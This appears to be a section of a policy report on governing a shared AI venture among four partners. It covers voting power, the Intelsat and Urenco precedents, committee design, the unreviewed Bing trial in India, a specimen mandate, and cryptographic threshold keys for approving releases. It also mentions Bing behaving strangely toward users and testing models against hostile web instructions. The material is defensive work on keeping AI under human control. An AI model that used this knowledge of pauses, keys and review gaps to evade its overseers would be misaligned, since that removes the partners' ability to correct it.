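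He also argues that ownership would be less unequal than under a project owned by the American government, which would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The national project scores about 0.96, even if all Americans share it equally, and world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Poor countries would still have very little say. On the forum LessWrong, which republished the paper, one commenter objected that the proposal would legitimise a huge windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who in the commenter's view had made the world less safe. Another wanted to dilute the founders' and investors' shares so that they would not hold most of the votes.

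The worry about votes is well founded, because a partner's votes can far exceed its stake. Bostrom's example company has shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, though the figures are only illustrative. If one person holds a thousandth of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote, that person has a majority. In a venture worth 100 units, that person's stake is 0.1 units. If they could gain 60 units from a breach and had posted no bond, the chance of detection would have to reach 99.8 per cent before honesty became the better choice. Partners who give anyone more votes than its stake would earn should ask for a bond to make up the difference.

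### How votes turn into power

A partner's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence, because a vote matters only when it changes the result. The usual measure of influence is the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965. He had examined the board of Nassau County, New York, where three of the six members together held 25 of the 115 votes but could never affect a decision.

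To calculate the index, list every combination of partners with enough votes to pass a proposal. A partner is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without it. Count the combinations in which each partner is decisive, then divide by the total for all partners. If ηᵢ is the count for partner i, its index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

When a proposal needs more than half the votes, seven combinations can pass it: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and all four partners together. A is decisive in five of them, B in three, C in three and D in one (BCD). The total is 12, so A has 5/12 of the power, B and C have 3/12 each and D has 1/12. B owns 50% more than C but has no more power, because replacing B with C never changes whether a coalition can pass a proposal.

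| Votes needed | Combinations that pass, out of 16 | A | B | C | D | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 7 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | Nobody |
| Two thirds | 5 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | A |
| Two thirds, from at least three partners | 4 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | A |
| Three quarters | 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | A or B |
| All | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Anyone |

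Raising the threshold from a majority to two thirds gives A a veto, because B, C and D have only 60 votes between them. It also weakens C, although many people expect a higher threshold to protect minorities. The other three partners can vote in eight ways, and C's vote decides the result in three of them under the majority rule but in only one under the two-thirds rule. The counts for A, B and D stay the same. D's index rises from 1/12 to 1/10 only because C's loss reduces the total count from 12 to 10. D gains more if a decision needs both two thirds of the votes and the support of at least three partners, because D's vote then decides the result in two of the eight cases.

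The index treats every combination as equally likely, but real partners may vote together. If C sells its products through A and always votes with it, their 60 votes settle every majority decision, and B and D have no power over the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index, which considers the order in which partners join a coalition, gives A 7/12 under the two-thirds rule instead of 5/10. The exact fractions are therefore not very reliable, but the calculation is useful for finding votes that cannot affect a decision and vetoes that nobody meant to grant.

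### Choosing a threshold for each decision

Under a majority rule, A and C's 60 votes are enough to approve A's plan to let the system make payments. Under a two-thirds rule, they also need B or D, who can block the plan if both refuse. A would probably approach D first, since D's 10 votes are enough and D may ask for less than B.

Any supermajority also favours whatever is already in place. If the payment tool is running and disconnecting it takes two thirds of the votes, A alone can keep it running. The partners could avoid this by applying the high threshold to the riskier option, whether or not that option is new. For example, connecting the tool might take two thirds, and the approval might lapse after a year unless two thirds renew it. B and D could then use their 40 votes to block renewal. This makes unnecessary stoppages more likely, so it suits decisions where a mistake would be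 hard to reverse. A majority is enough for routine budgets and repairs. If every decision required unanimity, only one of the 16 possible combinations of votes would pass, and the partners would soon be relying on whatever deadlock clause they had written.

### Why a small partner would stay and keep watch

D's stake is worth 10 units only if the others run the venture for everyone's benefit. Suppose they can always outvote D and they award themselves the best contracts, so that D's stake is worth only 6 units. The detection probability needed to keep D honest without a bond then rises from 0.86 to 0.91, and a unit of monitoring effort during a breach saves D 0.3 units instead of 0.5. Taking power from a small partner therefore gives it more reason to cheat and less reason to monitor the others.

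D also has little reason to look for evidence against A if A can veto the verdict. Excluding the accused partner from the vote would remove A's veto but give B one. Of the 60 votes left, C and D together have exactly 30, which is not a majority, so no verdict could pass without B. If each of the three has one vote instead, any two can decide, and D's vote counts as much as B's. Some rights, such as reading the records and calling for an inspection, should need no vote, so that D can follow up a suspicion even when the others would prefer not to know.

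A more gradual threat to D is the rising cost of AI. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware and electricity for a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They warn that their method has significant limitations, but even much slower growth would force the partners to keep paying in. Suppose the venture has to raise another 100 units, D can't afford its share and the others cover it. D's 10 units are now 5 per cent of the venture, and A has 42.2 per cent of the votes, B 31.7 and C 21.1.

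Under a majority rule, any two of A, B and C can now pass a proposal, and D's vote can never change a result. A's power has also fallen, from 5/12 to 1/3, even though its share has grown. D is still an owner, but the others have no reason to seek its support in a majority vote. The rule that requires two thirds of the votes from at least three partners avoids this problem, because D keeps 2/10 of the power after the fundraising. The larger partners may resent giving so much influence to a partner that has stopped paying. They could limit the rule to decisions about safety and ownership, where D's independence is most useful to them.

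### Intelsat's two constitutions

Intelsat had to solve these problems with a partner even larger than A. In 1962 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. That year it passed a law to create a global satellite network with other countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. The law provided for a private company, Comsat, which was founded on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half of it and the public owned the other half, and the President appointed 3 of its 15 directors.

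The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed interim terms for Intelsat in August 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes depended on estimates of international telephone traffic. These estimates also included long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which inflated the American figure. Comsat, the American member, began with about 60 per cent of the votes and also managed the system, which made it a host with an outright majority in the terms of the four-partner example.

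The other members accepted this because the agreement stopped Comsat from deciding important matters alone. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required the governing committee to aim for unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes could decide ordinary questions. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the choice of satellite, needed total votes at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's own. Comsat held about 60 per cent, so these decisions needed more than 72 per cent. A quorum required the members present to hold 8.5 points more than Comsat's own vote, so Comsat could not form one by itself.

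The negotiators also planned for deadlock. If the committee failed to agree within 60 days on certain budgets, contracts and launches, or on the type of satellite for global coverage, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Forethought points out that Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on these matters, but could not stop it if it won over those three countries. Comsat kept its veto throughout, because the other members combined had only about 40 per cent.

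Copying this rule without checking the numbers would be a mistake. In the four-partner venture, the threshold would be A's 40 votes plus 12.5, or 52.5. The combinations that reach it are the same ones that already have a majority, so the margin would not restrain anyone. It worked at Intelsat because the largest member started with more than half the votes.

The interim agreement also protected Comsat from newcomers. Each new member reduced everyone else's share in proportion, but newcomers could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, which kept the American share just above half. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The new terms were planned for January 1970 but took effect in February 1973. The old terms applied until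 then, so Comsat kept its majority for three more years. Partners who accept unfavourable terms for a trial period should make sure those terms don't simply continue if the talks run late.

The new terms changed the balance. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), each member's investment share followed its actual use of the satellites. An assembly of governments gave each state one vote and decided substantive questions by a two-thirds majority. Day-to-day decisions stayed with a board whose votes were still weighted. Forethought reports that the American share could not exceed 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. Comsat gave up management after a transition that lasted until 1979.

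Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and had a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then faced competition from domestic and regional satellites, and later from fibre-optic cables. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices there, and because it charged all users the same rates, it had to cut them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War removed much of America's political interest in the project. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

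### What held it together

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that countries can share a commercially and strategically important technology. But Intelsat is only one case, and its voting rules only partly explain its success. A satellite telephone call needs an earth station at each end, so Comsat needed foreign partners even though it could build the satellites without them. The Europeans considered a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough. Members also received a return on their investment, free use of inventions made under Intelsat's contracts and, when bids were equally good, a share of the work roughly in line with their votes. Most decisions were unanimous, which may mean that the rules encouraged compromise or that members seldom disagreed about anything vital.

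Intelsat's members depended on one another because each needed partners at the other end of the line. Much of that dependence would be missing from an AI consortium, where a partner could take a copy of the model and use it without the others. Intelsat's members also shared technical data from their contracts, but they could leave out data about launchers, which resembled long-range missiles. Partners can't separate the sensitive parts of an AI model in the same way, because the weights that help a company write software may also help someone attack a computer network.

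Forethought also notes that AGI would probably matter more to armies than communications satellites did, and that governments have had less to do with developing it. Another difference is that the United States depends on its allies for AI hardware, especially on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This strengthens the allies' bargaining position but may prolong the talks. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was willing to promise renegotiation, trading later influence for control over the early decisions. A partner that expects its AI lead to grow has no reason to accept such a trade.

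### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill drew on this history to draft a constitution in a 2026 note for Forethought. He describes it as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

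Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Everyone else, including the eight other founders, would have a Banzhaf index of zero. MacAskill intends this because he thinks that the United States would not join otherwise and that the project must act quickly. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. They include choosing the company that builds the system, constraining the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Starting a training run isn't on the list, so the United States might be able to order one alone, subject to a safety policy that would itself need two thirds of the votes.

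If every share has a vote, the United States can block any major decision, because the other shareholders have only 48 per cent of the votes. To pass one, it needs another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have only 15 per cent, which is too little to block a decision by votes alone. But the founders' condition requires two thirds of the nine founders, or six, to agree, so any four can block a major decision. If the eight hold equal shares, four of them have 7.5 per cent of the equity.

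But not every share has a vote. Companies' shares don't, and some of the 23 per cent will be unsold at first. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing may not have votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and some of those countries would not be members. MacAskill doesn't specify whether decisions need two thirds of all equity or only of the shares that vote. The first would require a much larger majority of the voting shares.

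| Shares counted in the total | US share of that total | What the US needs to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, with every share voting | 52% | 14.7 more points |
| 77, leaving out the 23 for sale | 67.5% | Nothing |
| 67, founders' shares only | 77.6% | Nothing |
| All 100, with only founders voting | 52% | All eight other founders |

In the last row the founders together hold 67 per cent, only a third of a percentage point more than the two thirds they need, so any founder holding more than that third of a point could block everything. In the two middle rows the United States reaches two thirds alone, and it could do so on the first day, before anyone has bought a share. Only the founders' condition would restrain it then.

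The draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves that condition out. It requires two thirds of the vote share for major decisions but sets no minimum number of founders who must agree. This may be an oversight in an informal draft, but it could change who controls the project. If only the founders vote and only their shares count, the condition means that the United States needs at least five of the other eight founders, and its Banzhaf index is about 25 per cent. Without the condition, its index is 100 per cent, and it could even amend the treaty alone. The condition therefore belongs in the binding text, along with a definition of the total used to calculate the two thirds and a rule that amendments also need the founders' consent.

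Even a well-drafted treaty may not hold. Bostrom recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill's written agreements of 1943 and 1944 included a commitment to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but that Congress ended this cooperation with Britain in 1946. Under American law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. He thinks foreign shareholders in an American company would be safer, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

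One of his own examples suggests that such payment may be worth little. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the tribe about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A country that joined an AI project to have a say over how it develops would have a similar complaint, because compensation would not restore its vote. MacAskill and Bostrom both suggest backing the legal promises with kill switches that several countries share.

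## Setting up the standing oversight committee

Suppose A plans to let the system make payments. B and D can vote against the plan only if somebody tells them about it before A connects the payment tool. A standing committee gives the partners a fixed place to bring such proposals, and staff who will notice when a partner hasn't submitted one.

Little has been written about committees shared by rival developers. The nearest research concerns AI ethics boards, which single companies set up to advise or restrain themselves. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) details the choices involved, most of which also arise in a consortium. It also describes two failures. Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes tasers, lost nine of its board's eleven members in 2022 after it announced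 taser-equipped drones for schools without first consulting the board.

### What the committee decides

The partners need a short list of reserved decisions, which A can't take alone even when it is sure the others would agree. In the example, the list would cover training that changes the weights, connecting a new tool, copying or moving the weights, changing the specification, removing a safeguard, and giving more people access to the weights. A's engineers could do everything else and report it each month. A much longer list would give D more to read than its staff could handle, and would tempt A to run small experiments without asking.

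When it is unclear whether an action is on the list, the consortium's secretariat should decide, because A would be judging its own case. For example, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, alleged in 2023 memos that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a colleague that the GPT-4 Turbo model needed no safety approval. Altman had apparently cited the company's general counsel, who told the colleague he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI has since downplayed the matter.

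A committee that can only advise is much weaker than one that can block a decision. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it. Fortune (2024) reported that by September he had left the committee and it had gained the power to delay launches until the company addressed safety concerns.

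Schuett and colleagues think that a board inside a company can hardly ever bind the company legally. An external board can bind it by contract, but a company that ignores the board is, legally, at worst liable for breach of contract. The consortium's committee has an advantage because it rests on an agreement between companies that can sue one another. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a company's directors might keep the right to override the board. In a consortium, A's directors can't have that right, so any appeal has to go to all four partners.

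### Who sits on it

B's representative can commit B, knows what B's engineers can do, and will look after B's money. But a representative who acts on B's instructions may have to check with B whenever the facts change during a meeting. B may also later penalize an employee who votes against a profitable launch. Schuett and colleagues make this point about internal boards, whose members have little protection if they recommend something unpopular.

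Independent members can speak more freely, but they take longer to learn how a company works, and few companies will let outsiders make binding decisions about their main product. The partners could compromise by adding two independent members to the four representatives. These two would have no vote on commercial matters or releases, but either could delay a reserved decision once, for 14 days, and order an outside test. A determined majority could still get its way, but B and D would hear a technical opinion that A didn't pay for alone.

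Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice. In a consortium, a single five-year term might be better, because a member hoping for reappointment would have reason to please A. Schuett and colleagues advise against letting a company remove members because of their decisions. They also recommend that a special committee choose the first members, since a bad choice at the start can end a board, as it did at Google.

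Most of the listed boards have between 10 and 20 members. Six members should be enough for four companies, provided they have staff and give the work substantial time. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year.

### A secretariat that can read the evidence

D can't judge A's test results without engineers. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, D's stake of 10 units implies a profit of about 1 unit a year. If a technical team costs 0.5 units a year, D would spend half its profit on hiring its own. If the four developers shared a team of the same size, A would pay 0.20 units a year, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05.

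The shared secretariat has to answer to the committee. Engineers on loan from developer A would understand the system best, but they would expect to return to A, so the secretariat should hire most of its own staff. The developers should also fund it in advance. Meta funds the trust behind its Oversight Board several years ahead, which makes it harder to threaten to cut the board's budget of about $20 million a year.

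Manheim and Homewood say a supervisor usually has to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its components, how those components interact, and how the whole system responds to different kinds of change. Without this understanding, a person's approval of each decision may be only a formality. In the payment example, the secretariat would need to know which permissions the tool has, what the model does when a web page contains hostile instructions, and whether anyone can reverse a payment.

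The secretariat also needs information that A hasn't selected. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold material, send it late or bury the important part in a long document. They note that managers' reports may be too favourable and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so a board should compare several sources. The secretariat should therefore be able to read the original logs, ask for any document about the system, and interview engineers without their managers present. Staff at every partner should be able to report concerns to it directly. The secretariat needs these rights before a dispute arises.

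### Meetings, emergencies and records

Monthly meetings are frequent enough for planned changes if members receive the papers ten days ahead. A late paper should wait for the next meeting. Otherwise A gains by sending a 300-page test report the night before, because B has to choose between approving it unread and seeming obstructive.

Attendance rules can change results. If a decision takes a majority of the partners present and only three attend, two of them can pass it. The partners can prevent this by requiring a majority of all partners. They also need a way to proceed when someone stays away on purpose, such as a second meeting with a lower quorum.

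Some decisions must be made before the committee can meet. The table extends the earlier shutdown example, with the same assumptions, to rules that need two or three partners.

| Partners needed to stop the system | Real emergencies stopped | Chance of a needless stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | Below 0.001% |
| Any three | 82% | 0.05% |
| Any two | 97% | 1.4% |
| Any one | 99.8% | 19% |

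Requiring two partners to agree on a pause catches nearly as many emergencies as letting one act alone, with far fewer false alarms. The last column overstates the risk for two or more partners, because their false alarms would have to happen at the same time, not just in the same year. But reaching a second partner at night takes time. One partner could therefore be allowed to pause a tool for 72 hours, but need a second partner's agreement to extend the pause to 14 days.

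The rule for day 15 is harder to choose. If restarting the tool takes the same vote as approving it, a minority can end an approval early and may use that power to bargain. If the tool restarts automatically, A only has to wait. The first rule is safer for payments, where a mistake may be irreversible, and the second would be enough for a feature that only changes the layout of answers.

Minutes should record how each partner voted and why. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, objected to the terms on which the company created its for-profit arm. According to notes from the time, he voted against them, but the official minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says that several employees also remember him abstaining. Asking each member to confirm their own vote in writing would prevent most such disputes. Meta's board circulates its minutes within a week, while people still remember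 what they said.

Outsiders may read the committee's records years later, and if the committee has written down its reasons, witnesses will have less to reconstruct. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that in May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI heard from a former safety employee and a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman.

If the committee can't agree, the partners' chief executives may have to decide. This is useful when the representatives lack authority to compromise, but it also gives partner A a second chance to win, before a more sympathetic group. The chief executives should receive the same papers as the committee, including the dissents, and vote under the same rule.

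### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried something close to this. In an account of its safety policies for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. It said they had also agreed that a model crossing certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or before either company later put it into a product.

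Teams from both companies prepared the papers, using Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The papers recorded how the teams had identified, measured and managed the risks, including by trying to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, by using outside evaluations. By 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, because a search engine can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

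It is sensible for the joint board to consider what the model can do and for the company that sells the product to consider what customers will do with it. But in its account, Microsoft doesn't name the board's members, give a voting rule or explain what would happen if one company went ahead without a review. It also doesn't mention independent members or staff who worked only for the board. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI announced is a separate body, which answers to OpenAI's directors and gives Microsoft no vote.

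### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, later said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. Roose (2024), who reported Kokotajlo's account in the *New York Times*, wrote that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

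Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. The NZ Herald printed a version of the article with that denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed its position, and Shaw said that Bing had run a small trial, or "flight", that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

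The main fact is well established because Microsoft admitted it against its own interest. Kokotajlo's claim that the board didn't try to stop the wider release rests on his word. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* had already reported in 2023 that public testing was under way in November 2022 and that users were running into problems, though this doesn't show which model was involved. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan repeated the story in a letter to Altman, but they relied on press reports, so their letter isn't separate confirmation.

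Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is puzzling, since Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021. The board may have changed its form, or the companies may have been unsure which body had authority. Someone at Microsoft may also have thought a small trial didn't count as a release. A mandate can prevent that last misunderstanding by defining a release as any use by people outside the partners' test teams, however few.

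OpenAI's directors learned of the test almost by accident. At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured them that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let customers retrain the model for their own tasks and one that let it act as a personal assistant. As another director, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about the breach in India, which Altman had not mentioned during hours of briefing the board.

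Microsoft was in A's position because it ran the model on its own machines and served customers through its own website. A joint board that reviewed only the papers sent to it could not have detected a trial for which nobody had sent papers. A live list of every running copy of the model would have helped, and so would requiring OpenAI's staff to report their suspicions to the board.

### A panel with one question to answer

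In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI created another joint safeguard. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and OpenAI stood to gain by announcing that it had. The revised agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such announcement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue to 2032 either way.

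Outside experts are well suited to judging a question on which both partners have money at stake. But the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so if OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The companies also announced the panel without naming its members or publishing the test they would apply.

In April 2026 the companies revised the agreement again so that OpenAI's payments would continue to 2030 whatever its technology achieved, up to a cap. This removed the panel's most obvious financial purpose about six months after they announced it. The change may have been a reasonable way to avoid a lawsuit over a vague word. It also shows how easily partners can remove a safeguard once both find it inconvenient. That harms nobody else when the dispute is about money, but the four partners should make a safety check slower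 to abolish, for instance by requiring 90 days' notice.

### Urenco's two levels

Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, has kept commercial management separate from government oversight for more than fifty years. The centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop the centrifuges together, and Urenco was founded in 1971.

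The Treaty of Almelo created a Joint Committee of government representatives. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The committee deals with safeguards against military use, secrecy rules, security procedures, exports, transfers of technology and changes of ownership. Urenco's managers run the plants and find the customers. This division of work spares the governments from discussing every purchase and prevents a manager with a sales target from deciding alone to share the technology.

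The governments have used these powers. Urenco agreed in 2003 to share its centrifuge business with the French company Areva, but France first had to sign a treaty with the three governments. It did so in 2005, and the deal closed in 2006. The need for unanimity also caused friction in the late 1970s, when the Dutch parliament wanted stricter conditions on enriched uranium for Brazil, but West Germany, which had sold Brazil reactors, wanted deliveries to go ahead.

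A similar split for A, B, C and D would leave prices, sales and routine repairs to managers and give the committee the decisions that could put the system in the wrong hands. Unanimity might suit one or two of these decisions, such as sending the weights to another company, but not every new version.

### What the Joint Committee could not see

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs while the Joint Committee was in place. In 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His clearance didn't cover the most sensitive designs, but in autumn 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant translating German reports on an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, later said he had seen secret drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, who did little.

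FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan that December and used the designs and his knowledge of suppliers to build its enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could watch him.

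The Joint Committee could have seen the security rules and asked whether contractors followed them, who was translating secret reports, and what clearance the translators held. But it would not have seen Khan copying a drawing in Amsterdam, and it would have heard of Veerman's warning only if FDO or the Dutch authorities had passed it on. The unanimity rule did not help either, because it covered only transfers that a government or the company proposed.

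The partners in an AI consortium face the same risk from each other's contractors, and the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can reach the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in any year. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 22 per cent. With 500, it is 92 per cent. This is a good reason to include the access list, contractors and all, among the reserved decisions. If a partner moves someone to other work because of a security worry, as FDO did with Khan, it should have to tell the secretariat within a day.

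### Signs that a committee is failing

A committee can meet every month and still have little influence. The clearest warning sign is that members keep hearing about decisions after someone has carried them out, as happened with the Indian test and Axon's drones. One such case might be a misunderstanding, but by the third, A has learned that it can easily get approval afterwards. The secretariat can measure how often this happens by comparing the date of each change in A's logs with the date of its approval.

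The committee can also easily count late papers. If half of them miss the ten-day deadline and the committee considers them anyway, the deadline has stopped working. Members may also have no technical help, or get it only from the partner that made the proposal. They then tend to ask about the summary, and the minutes record few requests for further tests.

Kokotajlo's broader complaint about the safety measures at OpenAI, including the joint board, was that they rarely seemed to slow anything down. A lack of refusals is hard to interpret, because good proposals deserve approval and engineers may improve a weak one before the vote. Suppose a careful committee would refuse one proposal in ten. It would still approve 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time, so 20 straight approvals prove little. It would approve 40 in a row only 1.5 per cent of the time. The minutes should therefore list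 not only refusals but also proposals that partners withdrew or changed after questions. If there are none of these either, the committee is probably approving whatever it receives.

### A specimen mandate

A, B, C and D might adopt the following text. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. Each partner appoints one representative. The partners jointly appoint two independent members, who serve a single term of five years and have not worked for any partner in the previous three.
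2. No partner may do any of the following without the committee's approval: train the system in a way that changes its weights; release a new version or connect a new tool; copy or move the weights; change the specification; remove a safeguard; or give anyone, including a contractor, access to the weights. A release means any use by people outside the partners' test teams.
3. If anyone doubts whether clause 2 applies, the director of the secretariat decides within two working days. The partner concerned waits for the answer.
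4. Approval takes two thirds of all votes, from at least three partners. A holds 40 votes, B 30, C 20 and D 10. Approval of a new tool lapses after one year. Either independent member may delay a decision once, for 14 days, and order an outside test.
5. The director hires the secretariat's technical staff. The partners pay for it in proportion to their stakes, three years in advance.
6. The secretariat may read all logs and documents about the system, see a live list of running copies, and interview any employee or contractor who works on it. Any of these people may report a concern to it in confidence.
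7. The committee meets monthly. Any member or the director may call an emergency meeting at 24 hours' notice. Papers arrive ten days before a monthly meeting, and late papers wait for the next one.
8. Three partners form a quorum. If too few attend, the director calls a second meeting within five days, at which two are enough. The vote required by clause 4 stays the same.
9. Any partner or the director may pause a version or tool for 72 hours. A second partner may extend the pause to 14 days. A carries out the order within one hour. After an extended pause, restarting takes a new approval under clause 4.
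10. The secretariat circulates minutes within one week. They record every vote, refusal, withdrawal and late paper, with dissents in the dissenters' own words. Each representative confirms their own vote in writing.
11. Any two partners may refer a decision to the four chief executives within seven days. The chief executives receive the same papers and decide within 14 days under clause 4. Nobody carries out the disputed action in the meantime.
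12. If the director suspects a breach, they tell the independent members and every partner not under suspicion within 24 hours. The agreement's rules on breaches then apply.
13. Changing this mandate takes a vote under clause 4 and 90 days' notice.

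## Making joint control technically binding

The specimen mandate forbids A from releasing a new version of the system without the committee's approval. But A operates the machines, which will run whatever its administrators load. If the committee rejects the payment tool, A can still connect it, much as Microsoft ran its trial in India without the joint board's review.

The partners can fix part of this by setting up the machines so that a new version won't start until several partners have approved it with their own cryptographic keys. A then needs their consent in practice as well as under the contract. This matters most when a breach would be so valuable to A that the risk of discovery afterwards would not deter it.

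### Dividing a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. Most threshold control is based on this method. The method is easiest to follow when k is 2, because two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, giving the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic wraps round at 11, like a clock with eleven hours, so 13 becomes 2. A receives f(1) = 10, B receives f(2) = 2, C receives f(3) = 5 and D receives f(4) = 8.

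If A and B meet, they can find the line's slope by subtracting A's share from B's, which gives 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 on this clock. They then step back from x = 1 to x = 0 to get the secret, f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7. C and D can get the same answer from their own shares. A alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits that value with some slope, so A learns nothing about the secret from its own share.

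For a larger k, the line becomes a curve with random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here s is the secret, and it takes k points to determine the curve. Real keys have nearly 80 digits instead of one, but computing the shares still takes a fraction of a second. The scheme is vulnerable at the start and the end, when one machine creates or reassembles the key and therefore holds all of it.

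### How many keys to require

A higher k makes misuse harder but delay more likely. Suppose each of the four partners has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable on any given day. Suppose also that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning a thief or dishonest employee can use it.

| Keys needed | Enough holders available | Enough keys compromised | Enough keys compromised if A is already cheating |
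|---|---|---|---|
| Any 2 | 99.95% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Any 3 | 98.6% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| All 4 | 81.5% | 0.0006% | 0.01% |

Requiring three keys looks like the best choice for approving releases. Requiring all four would leave nearly one request in five waiting, and requiring two gives weak protection against the partner the others worry about most. The last column is more useful for judging the risk of misuse by A, because A, as the host, already has one key.

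A three-key rule doesn't quite match the mandate, though, because B, C and D, with one key each, could release a version that their 60 votes are not enough to approve. To match the votes, the partners could split the key into two halves, give one half to A, and divide the other so that any two of B, C and D can recover it. Enough holders are then available 94.3 per cent of the time, and the chance that enough pieces are compromised is 0.04 per cent.

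These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which they often won't. If all four use the same key software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it exposes every key at once, the risk under the three-key rule rises from 0.05 per cent to about 1 per cent. The risk under the four-key rule also rises to about 1 per cent, so requiring the fourth key adds almost no protection. A storm or network failure that cuts off several holders at once similarly reduces availability. The partners can reduce these shared risks by using different suppliers and locations.

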